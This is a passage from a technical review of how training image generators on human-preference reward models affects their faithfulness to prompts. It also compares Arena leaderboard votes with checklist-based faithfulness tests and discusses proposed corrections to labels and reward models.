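| Ideogram 4 | Arena preference model and text accuracy | 26.6 | 28.5 |
| Ideogram 4 | PickScore and text accuracy | 33.4 | 40.3 |

For FLUX.2-dev, preference training made little difference overall, and the judges disagreed about which reward was better. But Gemini also picked separate winners for faithfulness and general quality. On faithfulness, both preference-trained versions lost more often than they won, and their share of wins kept falling as training went on. With the Arena preference model, general quality stayed level with or above that of the version without preference training. This is what one would expect if training improved looks at the expense of faithfulness. Ban, Hsu and colleagues attribute it to training on a single score, because a gain in whatever is easiest to improve can make up for a loss elsewhere.

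The Arena preference model was trained on far more labels than any public one, and they came from real users. It still did not prevent the loss, because more labels don't change how much weight users give to faithfulness.

After further training, Ideogram 4 lost heavily to its original version, but this is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it seems. Ban, Hsu and colleagues had found that such training could badly damage the generator's ability to write words in images, so they added a reward for text accuracy to all its runs, which were therefore not quite single-reward runs. The published figures also don't separate faithfulness from general quality for this generator, so either could explain the losses. The judges' instructions listed faithfulness to the prompt and the match between text and image as separate criteria, but had only one criterion for general quality. A judge that follows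 them may give faithfulness more weight than a voter would.

The image size and number of denoising steps used in training probably did not cause the losses. Both were smaller than in the test, which could have harmed any run. But when Ban, Hsu and colleagues kept them the same and added rewards for faithfulness and for leaving out unrequested content, Ideogram 4 trained with the Arena preference model won 55.3% of comparisons judged by Gemini.

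Both papers propose a combined reward and use the single-reward runs mainly as baselines. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the baselines, so a single reward might give somewhat better results if tuned carefully. Ban, Hsu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so the differences between runs may be partly due to chance.

### Stray text and unrequested photographs

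In examples from FLUX.2-dev, Ban, Hsu and colleagues saw that training on the Arena preference model alone led to generic embellishment and sometimes to missing content. In a more systematic check, they examined 205 failures of a version trained on preference, faithfulness and unrequested content together, and found two recurring faults.

One was stray text. An image had meaningless strings of letters on a napkin, although the prompt hadn't asked for any writing. The other was a drift towards photographs. When a prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's author, the untrained generator kept to that style, but the trained one made something close to a photograph.

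These faults come from a model trained on several rewards, so they are not direct evidence about training on preference alone. But Ban, Hsu and colleagues treat both as ways of exploiting the preference reward, and they report that some reward models encourage garbled text. The checklist did little to prevent the change of style. It averages about 18 questions per prompt, so an image that fails only the style question loses about an eighteenth of its checklist score, and a modest gain on the preference score can outweigh that.

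The drift towards photographs is the opposite of what Black and colleagues saw when training on the LAION predictor turned naturalistic pictures into drawings. Clark and colleagues likewise found that training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photographic. Each reward pushes images towards its own style, and a developer will notice the change only by testing prompts that ask for a different style. Prompts for photographs, for example, would not have revealed the problem with the Beskow illustration.

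### Training on faithfulness alone

Training on faithfulness alone also has drawbacks. FLUX.2-dev, trained only on the checklist score, won 37% of comparisons with its untrained version under both judges, a lower rate than after training on either preference reward. On a separate set of 791 prompts, it won 34%. Ban, Hsu and colleagues describe its images as washed out, and some had lost a style or scenery that the prompt requested.

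The effects on the older generators were milder. Training SD3.5 Medium on the checklist score raised that score by 8% but did not raise PickScore or HPSv3. The same training on FLUX.1-dev raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

Black and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A vision-language model described each image, and the reward was how closely the description matched the prompt. The images became much more faithful. The generator even improved on the dolphin prompt, which it had never got right before training, because it could apply what it had learned from easier prompts. But nearly all the images also became more like cartoons or artworks, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly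 have been cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that simple cartoons may be easier for the vision-language model to describe.

If the second explanation is right, a faithfulness reward has its own bias towards images that a machine can read easily. Plain backgrounds and clearly separated objects would help an image pass a checklist, and might also make it look washed out.

In the simple model, the covariance between the preference score and faithfulness determines whether training on one raises or lowers the other. So if training on the preference score lowers faithfulness, training on faithfulness should lower the preference score. The FLUX.1-dev runs fit this, since training on PickScore slightly lowered the checklist score and training on the checklist score slightly lowered PickScore. The SD3.5 Medium runs fit less well. HPSv3 training lowered faithfulness a great deal,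 but Ban, Xie and colleagues report no comparable fall in HPSv3 when they trained on faithfulness. One possible reason is that HPSv3 training moved the generator to images where the original relationship between the two scores no longer held, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

### Why preference training sometimes raises faithfulness

Some early runs made generators clearly more faithful. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. The generator drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time before this training and almost always afterwards. Clark and colleagues attribute such gains to PickScore and HPSv2, which compare the image with the prompt. The trained model was sometimes less faithful on style, adding rich detail when the prompt called for a simpler look.

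Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and asked people to compare pairs of images. People chose the trained generator's image 65.6% of the time when asked which was more consistent with the text, and 79.2% of the time when asked which had better quality. The researchers did not independently check what the images contained, so the halo effect could account for part of the 65.6%, although it is unlikely to explain the raccoon.

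One obvious difference between these runs and the later ones is the starting generator. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 often missed the main subject of a prompt, and a preference model can detect this error. A stronger generator usually gets the main subject right and makes smaller mistakes, such as a wrong count in a crowded scene. Preference models detect these less reliably, so the remaining score differences come mostly from looks. Ideogram 4's heavy losses fit this explanation.

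But the generator's strength can't be the whole explanation. Before training, FLUX.1-dev passed more checklist questions than SD3.5 Medium, yet HPSv3 training harmed SD3.5 Medium and not FLUX.1-dev. The amount of training may also matter, because FLUX.2-dev became steadily less faithful as its training continued. Stopping early could have made the reported loss of faithfulness much smaller with the same reward.

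The choice of reward matters more than the training method. Ban, Xie and colleagues used Flow-GRPO for all their reinforcement learning runs, and faithfulness rose in some and fell in others. Developers have also used Flow-GRPO with rewards based on what a program can check in the image, such as whether the requested words appear. A gain in faithfulness from such a run shows that reinforcement learning can teach a generator to follow prompts, but it is not evidence that training on preference labels can do the same.

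## Leaderboards ranked by public votes

Public votes train reward models and also produce the rankings companies quote when they release a generator. If voters reward looks over faithfulness, a generator could rank high while often leaving out part of the prompt. The simulated leaderboard of faces showed that attractiveness can change such a ranking. To see whether real rankings have this problem, researchers need to compare them with a separate measure of faithfulness.

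### From votes to a score

On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and sees two images from unnamed generators. The site shows the generators' names only after the visitor picks the better image. Like Pick-a-Pic users, these voters judge images for their own prompts and decide for themselves what "better" means.

A program fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving each generator one strength, β, instead of scoring each image, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Arena reports these strengths on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

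Arena's image leaderboard grew from 66 generators on 3 June 2026 to 88 by 29 November (Arena, 2026). In June, it had about 5.4 million votes, and an OpenAI model ranked first with 1,384 points, ahead of the runner-up with 1,280. In November, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led the art category with 1,422 points (Arena, 2026).

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that drop votes from people with odd voting patterns, limit the influence of often-repeated prompts, and remove conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. Early in 2026, Arena also began to filter out unsuitable image prompts, such as requests for a written CV or a video, which made up about 15% of the total. Strong generators then gained points and weak ones lost them. These filters reduce noise, but they do not affect a taste for beauty that careful voters share.

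A generator's rank also depends on what people ask for. About 43% of the prompts are for photographic or cinematic images. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits.

Companies can influence the rankings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examines undisclosed private testing on the site, where a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only some of the scores. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a typical error of 5 points, the best of the ten scores will be about 8 points too high on average. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model gets enough new votes after its release.

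### Checklists for faithfulness

A checklist measures faithfulness without relying on which image people prefer. In TIFA, which Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model turns the prompt into questions, and a second model answers them using the image. Unlike the CLIP score, the answers show which part of the prompt is missing from the image.

The Davidsonian Scene Graph, which Cho, Hu and colleagues published the same year and named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, adds dependencies between questions. There is no point in checking the colour of a cat if the image has no cat. Ban, Xie and colleagues use the same idea in Arena-T2I Hard, and illustrate it with the prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair". Suppose a generator draws a red fox on a blue chair, and a lenient judge treats the fox as the cat in the later questions:

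| Question | Depends on | Without dependencies | With dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | – | No | No |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | Yes | Fails automatically |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | Yes | Fails automatically |
| Score | | 80% | 40% |

An image of a red cat without a chair would also score 40%, while an orange cat on a blue chair would score 80%. How much a missing object lowers the score therefore depends on how many details the prompt gives about it, which may have little to do with how much the user cares about it. Extra content, such as a second red cat beside the chair, usually doesn't lower the score because the questions cover only what the prompt mentions.

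Older checklists have become too easy for strong generators. Ban, Xie and colleagues tested 11 commercial systems, which passed 84–95% of the questions in the Davidsonian Scene Graph's test set and 89–97% of those in DPG-Bench. For Arena-T2I Hard, they chose 310 of the prompts that people had submitted to Arena between January and March 2026, selecting those that were among the longest and had the most questions. These prompts average about 430 words and 31 questions. One asks for a portrait of a woman with two pupils in each eye, a tattoo with particular words and a lip ring, among many other details. The best system failed about 17 of that prompt's 74 questions.

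### The accuracy of the judges

Ban, Xie and colleagues checked the models that answer the questions against one person's answers to 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer as the person 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B did so 91.9% of the time. They used Gemini to rank the 11 systems and Qwen to train generators.

A judge that always answered "yes" would have been right about 70% of the time, which is the baseline for these figures. Mistakes matter more on unmet requirements, and the two judges passed between 15% and 19% of those that the person said the image had not met. A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, passed about half of them.

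The 100 prompts were ordinary ones, so accuracy on the long prompts could be lower. One mistake by a judge can also lead to others, because some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. For a prompt describing the Hindu god Vishnu under a peepal tree, Gemini found the tree when it received the questions one at a time, but not when it received them all together. Missing the tree made three more questions about the tree, its leaves and the light through it fail automatically.

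Mistakes like these make the percentages themselves uncertain. They do less harm to a ranking if they affect all the systems about equally.

### The two rankings compared

The table gives the percentage of questions each system passed and its rank among all the image generators on Arena at the time.

| System | Arena-T2I Hard | Davidsonian Scene Graph | Arena rank | Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
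| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85.5 | 94.6 | 3 | 1244 |
| Grok Imagine | 84.9 | 93.4 | 8 | 1170 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 79.6 | 94.2 | 4 | 1242 |
| Recraft-v4 | 78.7 | 91.4 | 29 | 1109 |
| Wan 2.6 | 76.8 | 91.7 | 21 | 1132 |
| Nano Banana | 76.8 | 92.1 | 14 | 1152 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 72.2 | 93.8 | 27 | 1115 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 68.0 | 92.8 | 17 | 1148 |
| Imagen 4 | 65.9 | 91.3 | 22 | 1130 |
| Hunyuan-image-3.0 | 60.9 | 83.7 | 15 | 1151 |
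| Ideogram 3 | 52.3 | 85.5 | 42 | 1049 |

Hunyuan-image-3.0 ranks 15th in Arena votes, ahead of Recraft-v4 at 29th, but Recraft ranks fourth of the 11 generators in faithfulness and Hunyuan ranks tenth. The gap in Arena ranks exaggerates the difference in votes, because many generators have similar scores. Hunyuan's 42-point lead means voters would choose its image over Recraft's about 56% of the time. But Hunyuan passed only 61% of the questions on the long prompts, while Recraft passed 79%.

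Ban, Xie and colleagues overstate their results when they write in their abstract that high arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness". The rank correlation between the Arena scores and the scores on the long prompts is about 0.65, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. In 40 of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 systems, the system with more support from voters is also the more faithful one. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that the two rankings are loosely correlated.

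Two tests of faithfulness, Arena-T2I Hard and the Davidsonian Scene Graph, also agree only imperfectly, with a rank correlation of about 0.77. So for these 11 systems, the votes are only a slightly worse guide to faithfulness on long prompts than an established faithfulness test. But with so few systems, all these correlations are imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.65 runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

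The votes were much less useful for choosing among average systems. Most of the agreement comes from the three systems at the top of both rankings and from Ideogram 3 at the bottom. Among the other seven, whose Arena scores lie within 43 points of one another, the correlation is about −0.3. The votes therefore did not help identify the more faithful of these seven, though seven systems are too few to show that voters prefer less faithful generators.

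### What the comparison can show about voters

The two rankings don't prove that voters reward either faithfulness or beauty. They are positively correlated, but strong generators tend to be better at everything. Ban, Xie and colleagues interpret the disagreements between the rankings as a preference for beauty, but they did not measure how attractive the 11 systems' images were. Voters may have reacted to distorted hands or a lack of realism. The rankings also use different prompts. The votes cover everything people ask for on Arena, where half of the prompts have fewer than 400 characters, while the checklist covers some of the longest. Recraft-v4 may simply be unusually good at long prompts, since it ranks only eighth of the 11 on the Davidsonian Scene Graph.

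This explanation doesn't work for Hunyuan-image-3.0, which comes last on the Davidsonian Scene Graph. On the long prompts, it was ninth or lower in every category, from portraits to 3D models. It also kept its advantage with voters as newer generators arrived. In Arena's art ranking of 29 November 2026, it was 42nd, ahead of Imagen 4 Ultra at 51st and GPT-Image-1 at 58th. On the art prompts in Arena-T2I Hard, it had passed 62.5% of the questions, against 69.3% for Imagen 4 Ultra and 77.8% for GPT-Image-1. Hunyuan is the clearest case here of a generator that people like more than its faithfulness suggests, although these results don't show what they like about it.

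Ban, Hsu and colleagues suggest another reason votes may be a poor measure of faithfulness. Requirements such as including every requested object may be too rare, or too weakly represented in the votes, to have much influence, however much voters care about them. The same problem complicated the object adherence ratings that Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson collected.

A more direct test would apply a checklist to the pairs of images that people voted on and count how often the winner passed more questions. The most informative pairs would be those in which the images were equally attractive or the more attractive one was less faithful.

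### Possible bias in the test

A Gemini model wrote the questions for Arena-T2I Hard, another Gemini model answered them, and a Gemini image generator came first. To check whether the choice of question writer affected the results, Ban, Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new questions. Every score fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, but no system moved by more than one place. Grok Imagine moved ahead of Gemini by a tenth of a point. Swapping those two in the main table would lower the correlation with the votes only from 0.65 to 0.63.

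Gemini still answered the questions in both versions, so this check cannot rule out that it scores Google's images too high. The positions of Imagen 4 and Imagen 4 Ultra, also from Google, suggest that any such bias isn't large enough to lift every Google system. A second judge from another company would test for this bias better.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for the length of the checklists. It describes the test set as averaging about 31 questions per prompt, but its comparison with GPT-5.4 gives about 10 for Gemini and 43 for GPT-5.4. The discrepancy doesn't affect the order of the systems, but it makes the fall in scores harder to explain.

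Six of the nine researchers work at the company that runs Arena. Their conclusion is more credible because it is unflattering to the company's main product. But they also propose using the checklist as a reward for training generators, and that proposal is more attractive if votes don't measure faithfulness.

### Style control for text

Arena has a similar problem with its chatbot rankings, where voters may reward long, neatly formatted answers. In August 2024, Li and colleagues introduced an adjustment that they call style control. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

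P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ × z))

For length, z is based on

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the fraction is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. Headings, bold text and lists each have their own term. The program estimates every γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. Each β then represents how well a model would do against an answer of the same length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect.

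The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

Style still affects rankings in late 2026. The table compares Arena's text ranking with and without style control. The two versions date from slightly different times in the autumn, so small differences between them mean little.

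| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with it | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 125 | 91 | 1417 | 1445 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 194 | 220 | 1366 | 1352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 291 | 262 | 1262 | 1322 |

With the adjustment, GPT-4.5's lead over gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company, grows from 51 points to 93, which means winning 63% of comparisons between them instead of 57%. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, trails gpt-oss-120b by 104 points without the adjustment and by only 30 with it. The top of the leaderboard changes less, and a Google model is first in both rankings. On 22 November, when it had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points.

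LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the list of features to include the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. The AI company Scale runs its own voting site and adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

### What style control cannot separate

Suppose one chatbot's answers are longer than another's and win 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points. If readers just like long answers, style control should remove that lead. But the longer answers may win because they include a step of reasoning that the shorter ones omit. If longer answers tend to be better for this reason across the site, the regression will count that benefit as an effect of length, and the adjustment will remove points the chatbot deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomized experiments to solve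 it. For example, a researcher could show voters the same answer with and without its headings.

The adjustment also covers only the listed features. A confident tone is harder to count than headings and could still raise a model's score. In experiments by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, it made crowdworkers miss factual errors. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently for chatbots that search the web, and went back to the ordinary formula for that ranking.

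Style control for images would be harder still. A program can count words and headings exactly, but it would have to estimate beauty with something like an aesthetic predictor, which has its own biases. If more beautiful images also tend to be more faithful, as they did in the MHP data, removing the effect of beauty would also remove some of the credit for faithfulness. The remaining score would combine faithfulness with everything else voters care about, such as realism and correct anatomy, so it could not replace a checklist.

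## Corrections to the labels and the reward models

A developer who wants a more faithful generator can correct the labels or the reward model before training it. Some proposals have raters do more than pick a single winner. Others change how raters work, recalculate an existing reward model's scores, or fit a reward model to one user's taste. Most of the evidence shows only that a corrected reward model agrees better with people's judgements, not that a generator trained on it will follow prompts better.

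### Scoring one quality at a time

Zhang and colleagues built MPS to give separate scores for aesthetics, detail, faithfulness and overall quality, using one network for all four. A short list of words stands for each quality. The list for faithfulness is "quantity", "attributes", "position", "number" and "location", while the list for aesthetics includes "light", "color" and "clarity". To score an image for one quality, the program works as follows:

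1. CLIP converts the words of the prompt, the words on the list and small patches of the image into lists of numbers.
2. The program measures how closely each word of the prompt is related to the list, and masks the words that fall below a threshold.
3. It combines each patch of the image with the remaining words, giving more weight to the words that fit the patch.
4. It compares the result with a summary of the whole prompt, which gives the score.

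Masked words still have some influence because of the last step. Zhang and colleagues added this step because short prompts may contain no word related to the quality.

The table shows the percentage of MHP labels that each model matched. The middle three rows are versions that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same data to find out which parts of MPS matter.

| Model | Overall | Aesthetics | Faithfulness | Detail |
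|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| PickScore's design, trained on MHP | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 57.5 |
| The same, with step 3 but no mask | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| MPS's design, with a separate model for each quality | 73.5 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 76.8 |
| MPS | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |

The mask raises accuracy on faithfulness by 11 points but makes almost no difference to the overall score. It is the only part of MPS that depends on the quality being scored, so without it the network gives an image the same score for all four qualities. When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy of MPS with the mask for each quality, accuracy on faithfulness was 79.7%. Training one network on all four qualities therefore adds about four points.

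MPS is also only about one point better than CLIP on faithfulness, even though CLIP was trained without preference labels. Its main advantage over CLIP is on detail. If a halo effect led annotators to give a striking picture with one boat a high faithfulness score, MPS learned to make the same mistake.

### Many small questions

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, split the judgement much further. Annotators answered about 60 yes/no questions on each of 48,000 images, such as whether the image was blurry or the hands had obvious errors. A vision-language model learned to give the same answers. The reward is then a simple sum:

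reward = sum of the weights of all questions answered "yes"

The researchers found the weights by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to 44,000 human choices, 24,000 from HPD v2 and 20,000 from ImageRewardDB. The table shows some of the results and each answer's rank correlation with human preference.

| Question | Weight | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image show the prompt? | 2.354 | 0.297 |
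| Is the image not empty? | 0.583 | 0.205 |
| Is the image not monotonous? | 0.211 | 0.271 |
| Does the image avoid being fragmented? | 0.115 | 0.288 |
| Are the colours bright? | 0.076 | 0.098 |
| Does the image avoid being blurry? | 0.065 | 0.284 |
| Are the colours beautiful? | 0 | 0.115 |

The question about the prompt has slightly more weight than all the others put together (about 2.24), even though more than half of the choices came from HPD v2, whose instructions put appeal first. This is further evidence that preference labels reward faithfulness as well as looks.

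The weights exaggerate the difference, though. A weight depends partly on how much the answers vary. The weight for a good-looking picture is also split among about 20 questions on composition and image quality, while the weight for matching the prompt falls on one question. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and the correlation for matching the prompt is only slightly stronger than those for fragmentation and blur. Xu and colleagues also set all negative weights to zero, so a weight of zero for beautiful colours doesn't mean that people dislike them.

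Asking a single question about the whole prompt may not catch the error in the boat picture. The image shows one boat on a river, which is most of "two boats on a river", so the answer may still be "yes". The checklists used to test generators avoid this by asking about each requirement separately.

Splitting the judgement lowers accuracy only slightly. VisionReward predicted 81.7% of the choices in HPD v2, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2. But on 500 pairs of images that all came from one generator, SDXL, VisionReward was right only 59.5% of the time and HPSv2 55.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Reinforcement learning compares images from one generator, so high accuracy on datasets that mix generators is weak evidence that a reward model will do well in training.

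### Leaving out the pairs that conflict

Separate scores also let a developer choose which pairs to train on. Xu and colleagues kept a pair only if one image scored at least as high as the other on every dimension. If a prompt asked for two boats, a striking picture with one boat and a plain picture with two would be excluded, so the generator would not learn from that pair. In their image experiment, about 760,000 of 1.77 million possible pairs met this condition.

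They tested the rule most directly on a video generator, CogVideoX-5B. Choosing training pairs by total reward lowered the generator's faithfulness score from 1.733 to 1.697, while using the rule raised it to 1.766. They used VisionReward both to choose the pairs and to score the results, so part of the improvement may come from the generator learning to score well on VisionReward rather than becoming more faithful.

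The image experiment used an outside measure, and its result is less encouraging. Direct preference optimization on ordinary Pick-a-Pic choices raised SDXL's CLIP score from 0.273 to 0.279, and training on the filtered VisionReward pairs raised it to the same level. The filtered pairs did better on the LAION aesthetic score, 5.61 against 5.51. By these measures, the filtered pairs made the images more attractive than the ordinary choices did, but no more faithful.

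### Marking the wrong region or the missing word

A developer can see from a low faithfulness score that something is wrong with an image, but not what. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three people annotate each of 18,000 images, mostly photorealistic ones from Pick-a-Pic. The annotators marked the places that looked implausible or contradicted the prompt, marked the words of the prompt that the image had left out or got wrong, and gave the image four scores from 1 to 5.

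Marking words in the prompt lets annotators record missing objects. An annotator can circle a black cat in the picture when the prompt asks for a yellow one, but a missing boat has no location to circle. If the prompt asks for two boats and the picture shows one, the annotator can mark the word "two" instead. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that absent objects are ambiguous to label, and suggest that this made the marked regions noisy.

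The model trained to predict these marks flagged only about a third of the words that people had marked, and about 62% of the words it flagged were ones people had marked. Its scores agreed least with people's on faithfulness, with a correlation of about 0.48, compared with 0.60 for aesthetics and 0.69 for plausibility.

In the same test, PickScore's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's ratings of faithfulness and 0.13 with their ratings of aesthetics. These correlations were calculated across images made for different prompts, which PickScore was not designed to compare. They are still evidence against the view that PickScore mainly measures beauty.

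Liang and colleagues also used their model to improve a generator called Muse. They made eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the best one if its predicted plausibility was high enough, and trained Muse on the images they kept. On 100 new prompts, people found the trained version's images more plausible than the original's 52% of the time and less plausible 17% of the time. This shows that detailed feedback can reduce flaws such as distorted hands and floating lamps, but not that it improves faithfulness, because neither the selection nor the comparison measured how well the images matched the prompt.

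*Mismatch Quest* (2023), from the same month, focuses more directly on faithfulness. It introduces a dataset for training models to explain in words how an image and its prompt disagree, and to mark the disagreement in the image. VisionReward's itemized questions and the checklists later served some of the same purposes, though without marking the image.

### Changing how raters work

Changing how the same raters work might also produce better labels. The clearest test of this is of question wording. In the faces study by Mannering and colleagues, asking about image quality instead of taste weakened the influence of attractiveness but did not remove it.

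A smaller change is to mention faithfulness in the guidelines. Ma and colleagues told the HPSv3 annotators to consider the match with the prompt, the aesthetic quality, and whether the scene was coherent and natural. The annotators then picked the one image they preferred. A conscientious rater could weigh all three and still choose the striking picture with one boat. HPSv3 was the most biased of the scorers against requests for unattractive images, so mentioning faithfulness was evidently not enough.

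*Finding the Subjective Truth* (2024), a benchmark built on 2 million votes, collects separate votes on which image raters prefer, which is more coherent, and which better matches the description. Raters see the prompt only for the last question, so votes on the first two can't reflect faithfulness. Attractiveness can still influence the votes on faithfulness, because those raters see how attractive the images are.

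For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues had annotators score each image before ranking the set. Comparing ImageRewardDB with other datasets can't show how much this helped, because their prompts, images and instructions also differ. In a controlled test, two groups would rank the same images, and only one group would score them first.

Another proposal is to have raters describe an image before they rank it. Someone who has just written "one boat" should find it harder to overlook the prompt's "two". In the psychology experiments, separating a saying's wording from its meaning reduced the effect of rhyme, but people who had to explain their choice of poster ended up liking it less. Descriptions may therefore improve labels of faithfulness but worsen labels of taste.

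Giving raters more time might also help, but none of these projects tested this directly. Raters often work fast. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, they make two judgements of faithfulness in about 15 seconds. In an example from Ma and colleagues, 19 people took an average of 5.7 seconds to answer, and the fastest took less than one second. A few seconds may be enough to count two boats but not to check an image against a 400-word prompt. Researchers could test this by setting a minimum viewing time for half of the raters and comparing both groups' answers with an independent count of the objects.

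The effect of training raters is uncertain. The annotators for ImageReward studied the guidelines and took a test, and the company hiring them rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers. Those hired still agreed with one another on only about 65% of pairs. The VisionReward annotators, who saw more than ten examples for each judgement, gave the same yes/no answer about 89% of the time. Narrow questions probably explain part of this higher agreement, but agreement is also easy when nearly every answer is "yes", as with whether an image is empty.

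Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee that their labels are accurate, either. For MHP, Zhang and colleagues disqualified applicants whose answers differed too much from the majority's. This removes careless raters, but if most people overlook a missing boat in a beautiful picture, it could also remove a rater who notices.

### Comparing an image's scores for altered prompts

A developer can also correct a finished reward model without collecting new labels. Kim and colleagues propose a method called TextNorm, which scores the same image against its own prompt and against altered versions of it. For a prompt about two dogs, the altered versions might mention three dogs or three cats. The adjusted score is the prompt's share of the total:

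adjusted score = exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + exp(r₂/τ) + …)

Here r₀ is the image's ordinary score for the real prompt, r₁, r₂ and so on are its scores for the altered ones, and τ controls how strongly differences count. Suppose, with invented numbers and τ = 1, that a reward model gives the two boat pictures these scores:

| Picture | "Two boats" | "One boat" | "Three boats" | Adjusted score |
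|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, with one boat | 8.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 0.35 |
| Plain, with two boats | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.58 |

The striking picture's ordinary score is 1.5 points higher than the plain picture's, but its adjusted score is lower because it fits "one boat" better than it fits its own prompt.

This correction removes the advantage of beauty if good looks add the same amount to an image's score whatever the prompt, because they then multiply every term in the fraction by the same number and cancel out. The striking picture could gain another five points in all three columns and its adjusted score would still be 0.35. The correction is incomplete if looks add more with some prompts than with others. It also can't make up for differences that the reward model doesn't detect. If a model can't distinguish one boat from two, its scores for the three prompts will be nearly equal, and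 both pictures will get an adjusted score of about a third.

The altered prompts need to be close to the original. Kim and colleagues used rules to write simple ones and had a language model write the rest, using examples of common failures. They tested the method on their set of 27,500 images. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 0.764 |
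| With random altered prompts | 0.641 |
| With altered prompts from a language model | 0.780 |
| The same, combined with ImageReward | 0.822 |

Comparing altered prompts accounts for less than a third of the improvement. Most comes from averaging the adjusted scores of two reward models and subtracting a penalty where they disagree. The full method did especially well on counts, reaching 81% compared with 73% for PickScore. Kim and colleagues lightly tuned its settings on the same benchmark, so the gain on new prompts could be smaller.

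They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the adjusted score, TextNorm, and had three people compare its images with those from the original model and from versions trained on ImageReward or PickScore. In one experiment, they generated 100 images per prompt and trained the model on the ten with the best scores. The TextNorm version got about twice as many wins for faithfulness, and its image quality was about the same or slightly better. With reinforcement learning, faithfulness improved more but image quality fell.

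Few corrections have been shown to produce a generator that people judge to be more faithful. The test used only 30 prompts, and nobody checked the contents independently. Kim and colleagues think that quality suffered because the benchmark's annotators were told to put faithfulness first. The cancellation may be another reason, because a score that ignores looks doesn't reward the generator for preserving them. Training on checklist scores alone had a similar drawback. The adjustment for attractive faces and the separate scores for content and beauty, both described earlier, are also meant to stop one quality from standing in for another, but they keep some reward for looks.

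### Models of one person's taste

A single reward model averages over people who disagree. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, fit a reward to each user instead. They start with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods, and compress them into 50 dimensions. A shared model scores every image on these dimensions, and each user gets a personal set of weights:

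user's reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₅₀ × s₅₀

The s values are the image's scores, and the w values are weights that a program fits to the user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Fifty weights fitted to only a few choices would be unreliable, so each weight is an average for all users plus a personal deviation, and the program penalises large deviations.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, holding back 50 of each user's choices. Personal weights predicted about 77% of those choices, and shared weights about 69.5%. Much of the apparent noise in preference labels is therefore stable disagreement between people.

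To generate images for a user, they left Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and adjusted its starting noise to raise the user's reward. GPT-5.5 built a profile of the user from ten past choices, then preferred the personalized image 63% of the time. Faithfulness to the prompt did not improve, but it did not clearly get worse either. The average CLIP score went from 0.2825 to 0.2813, and the personalized image had the higher score in 49.1% of pairs. This is some reassurance that images can be tailored to a user's taste without becoming less faithful.

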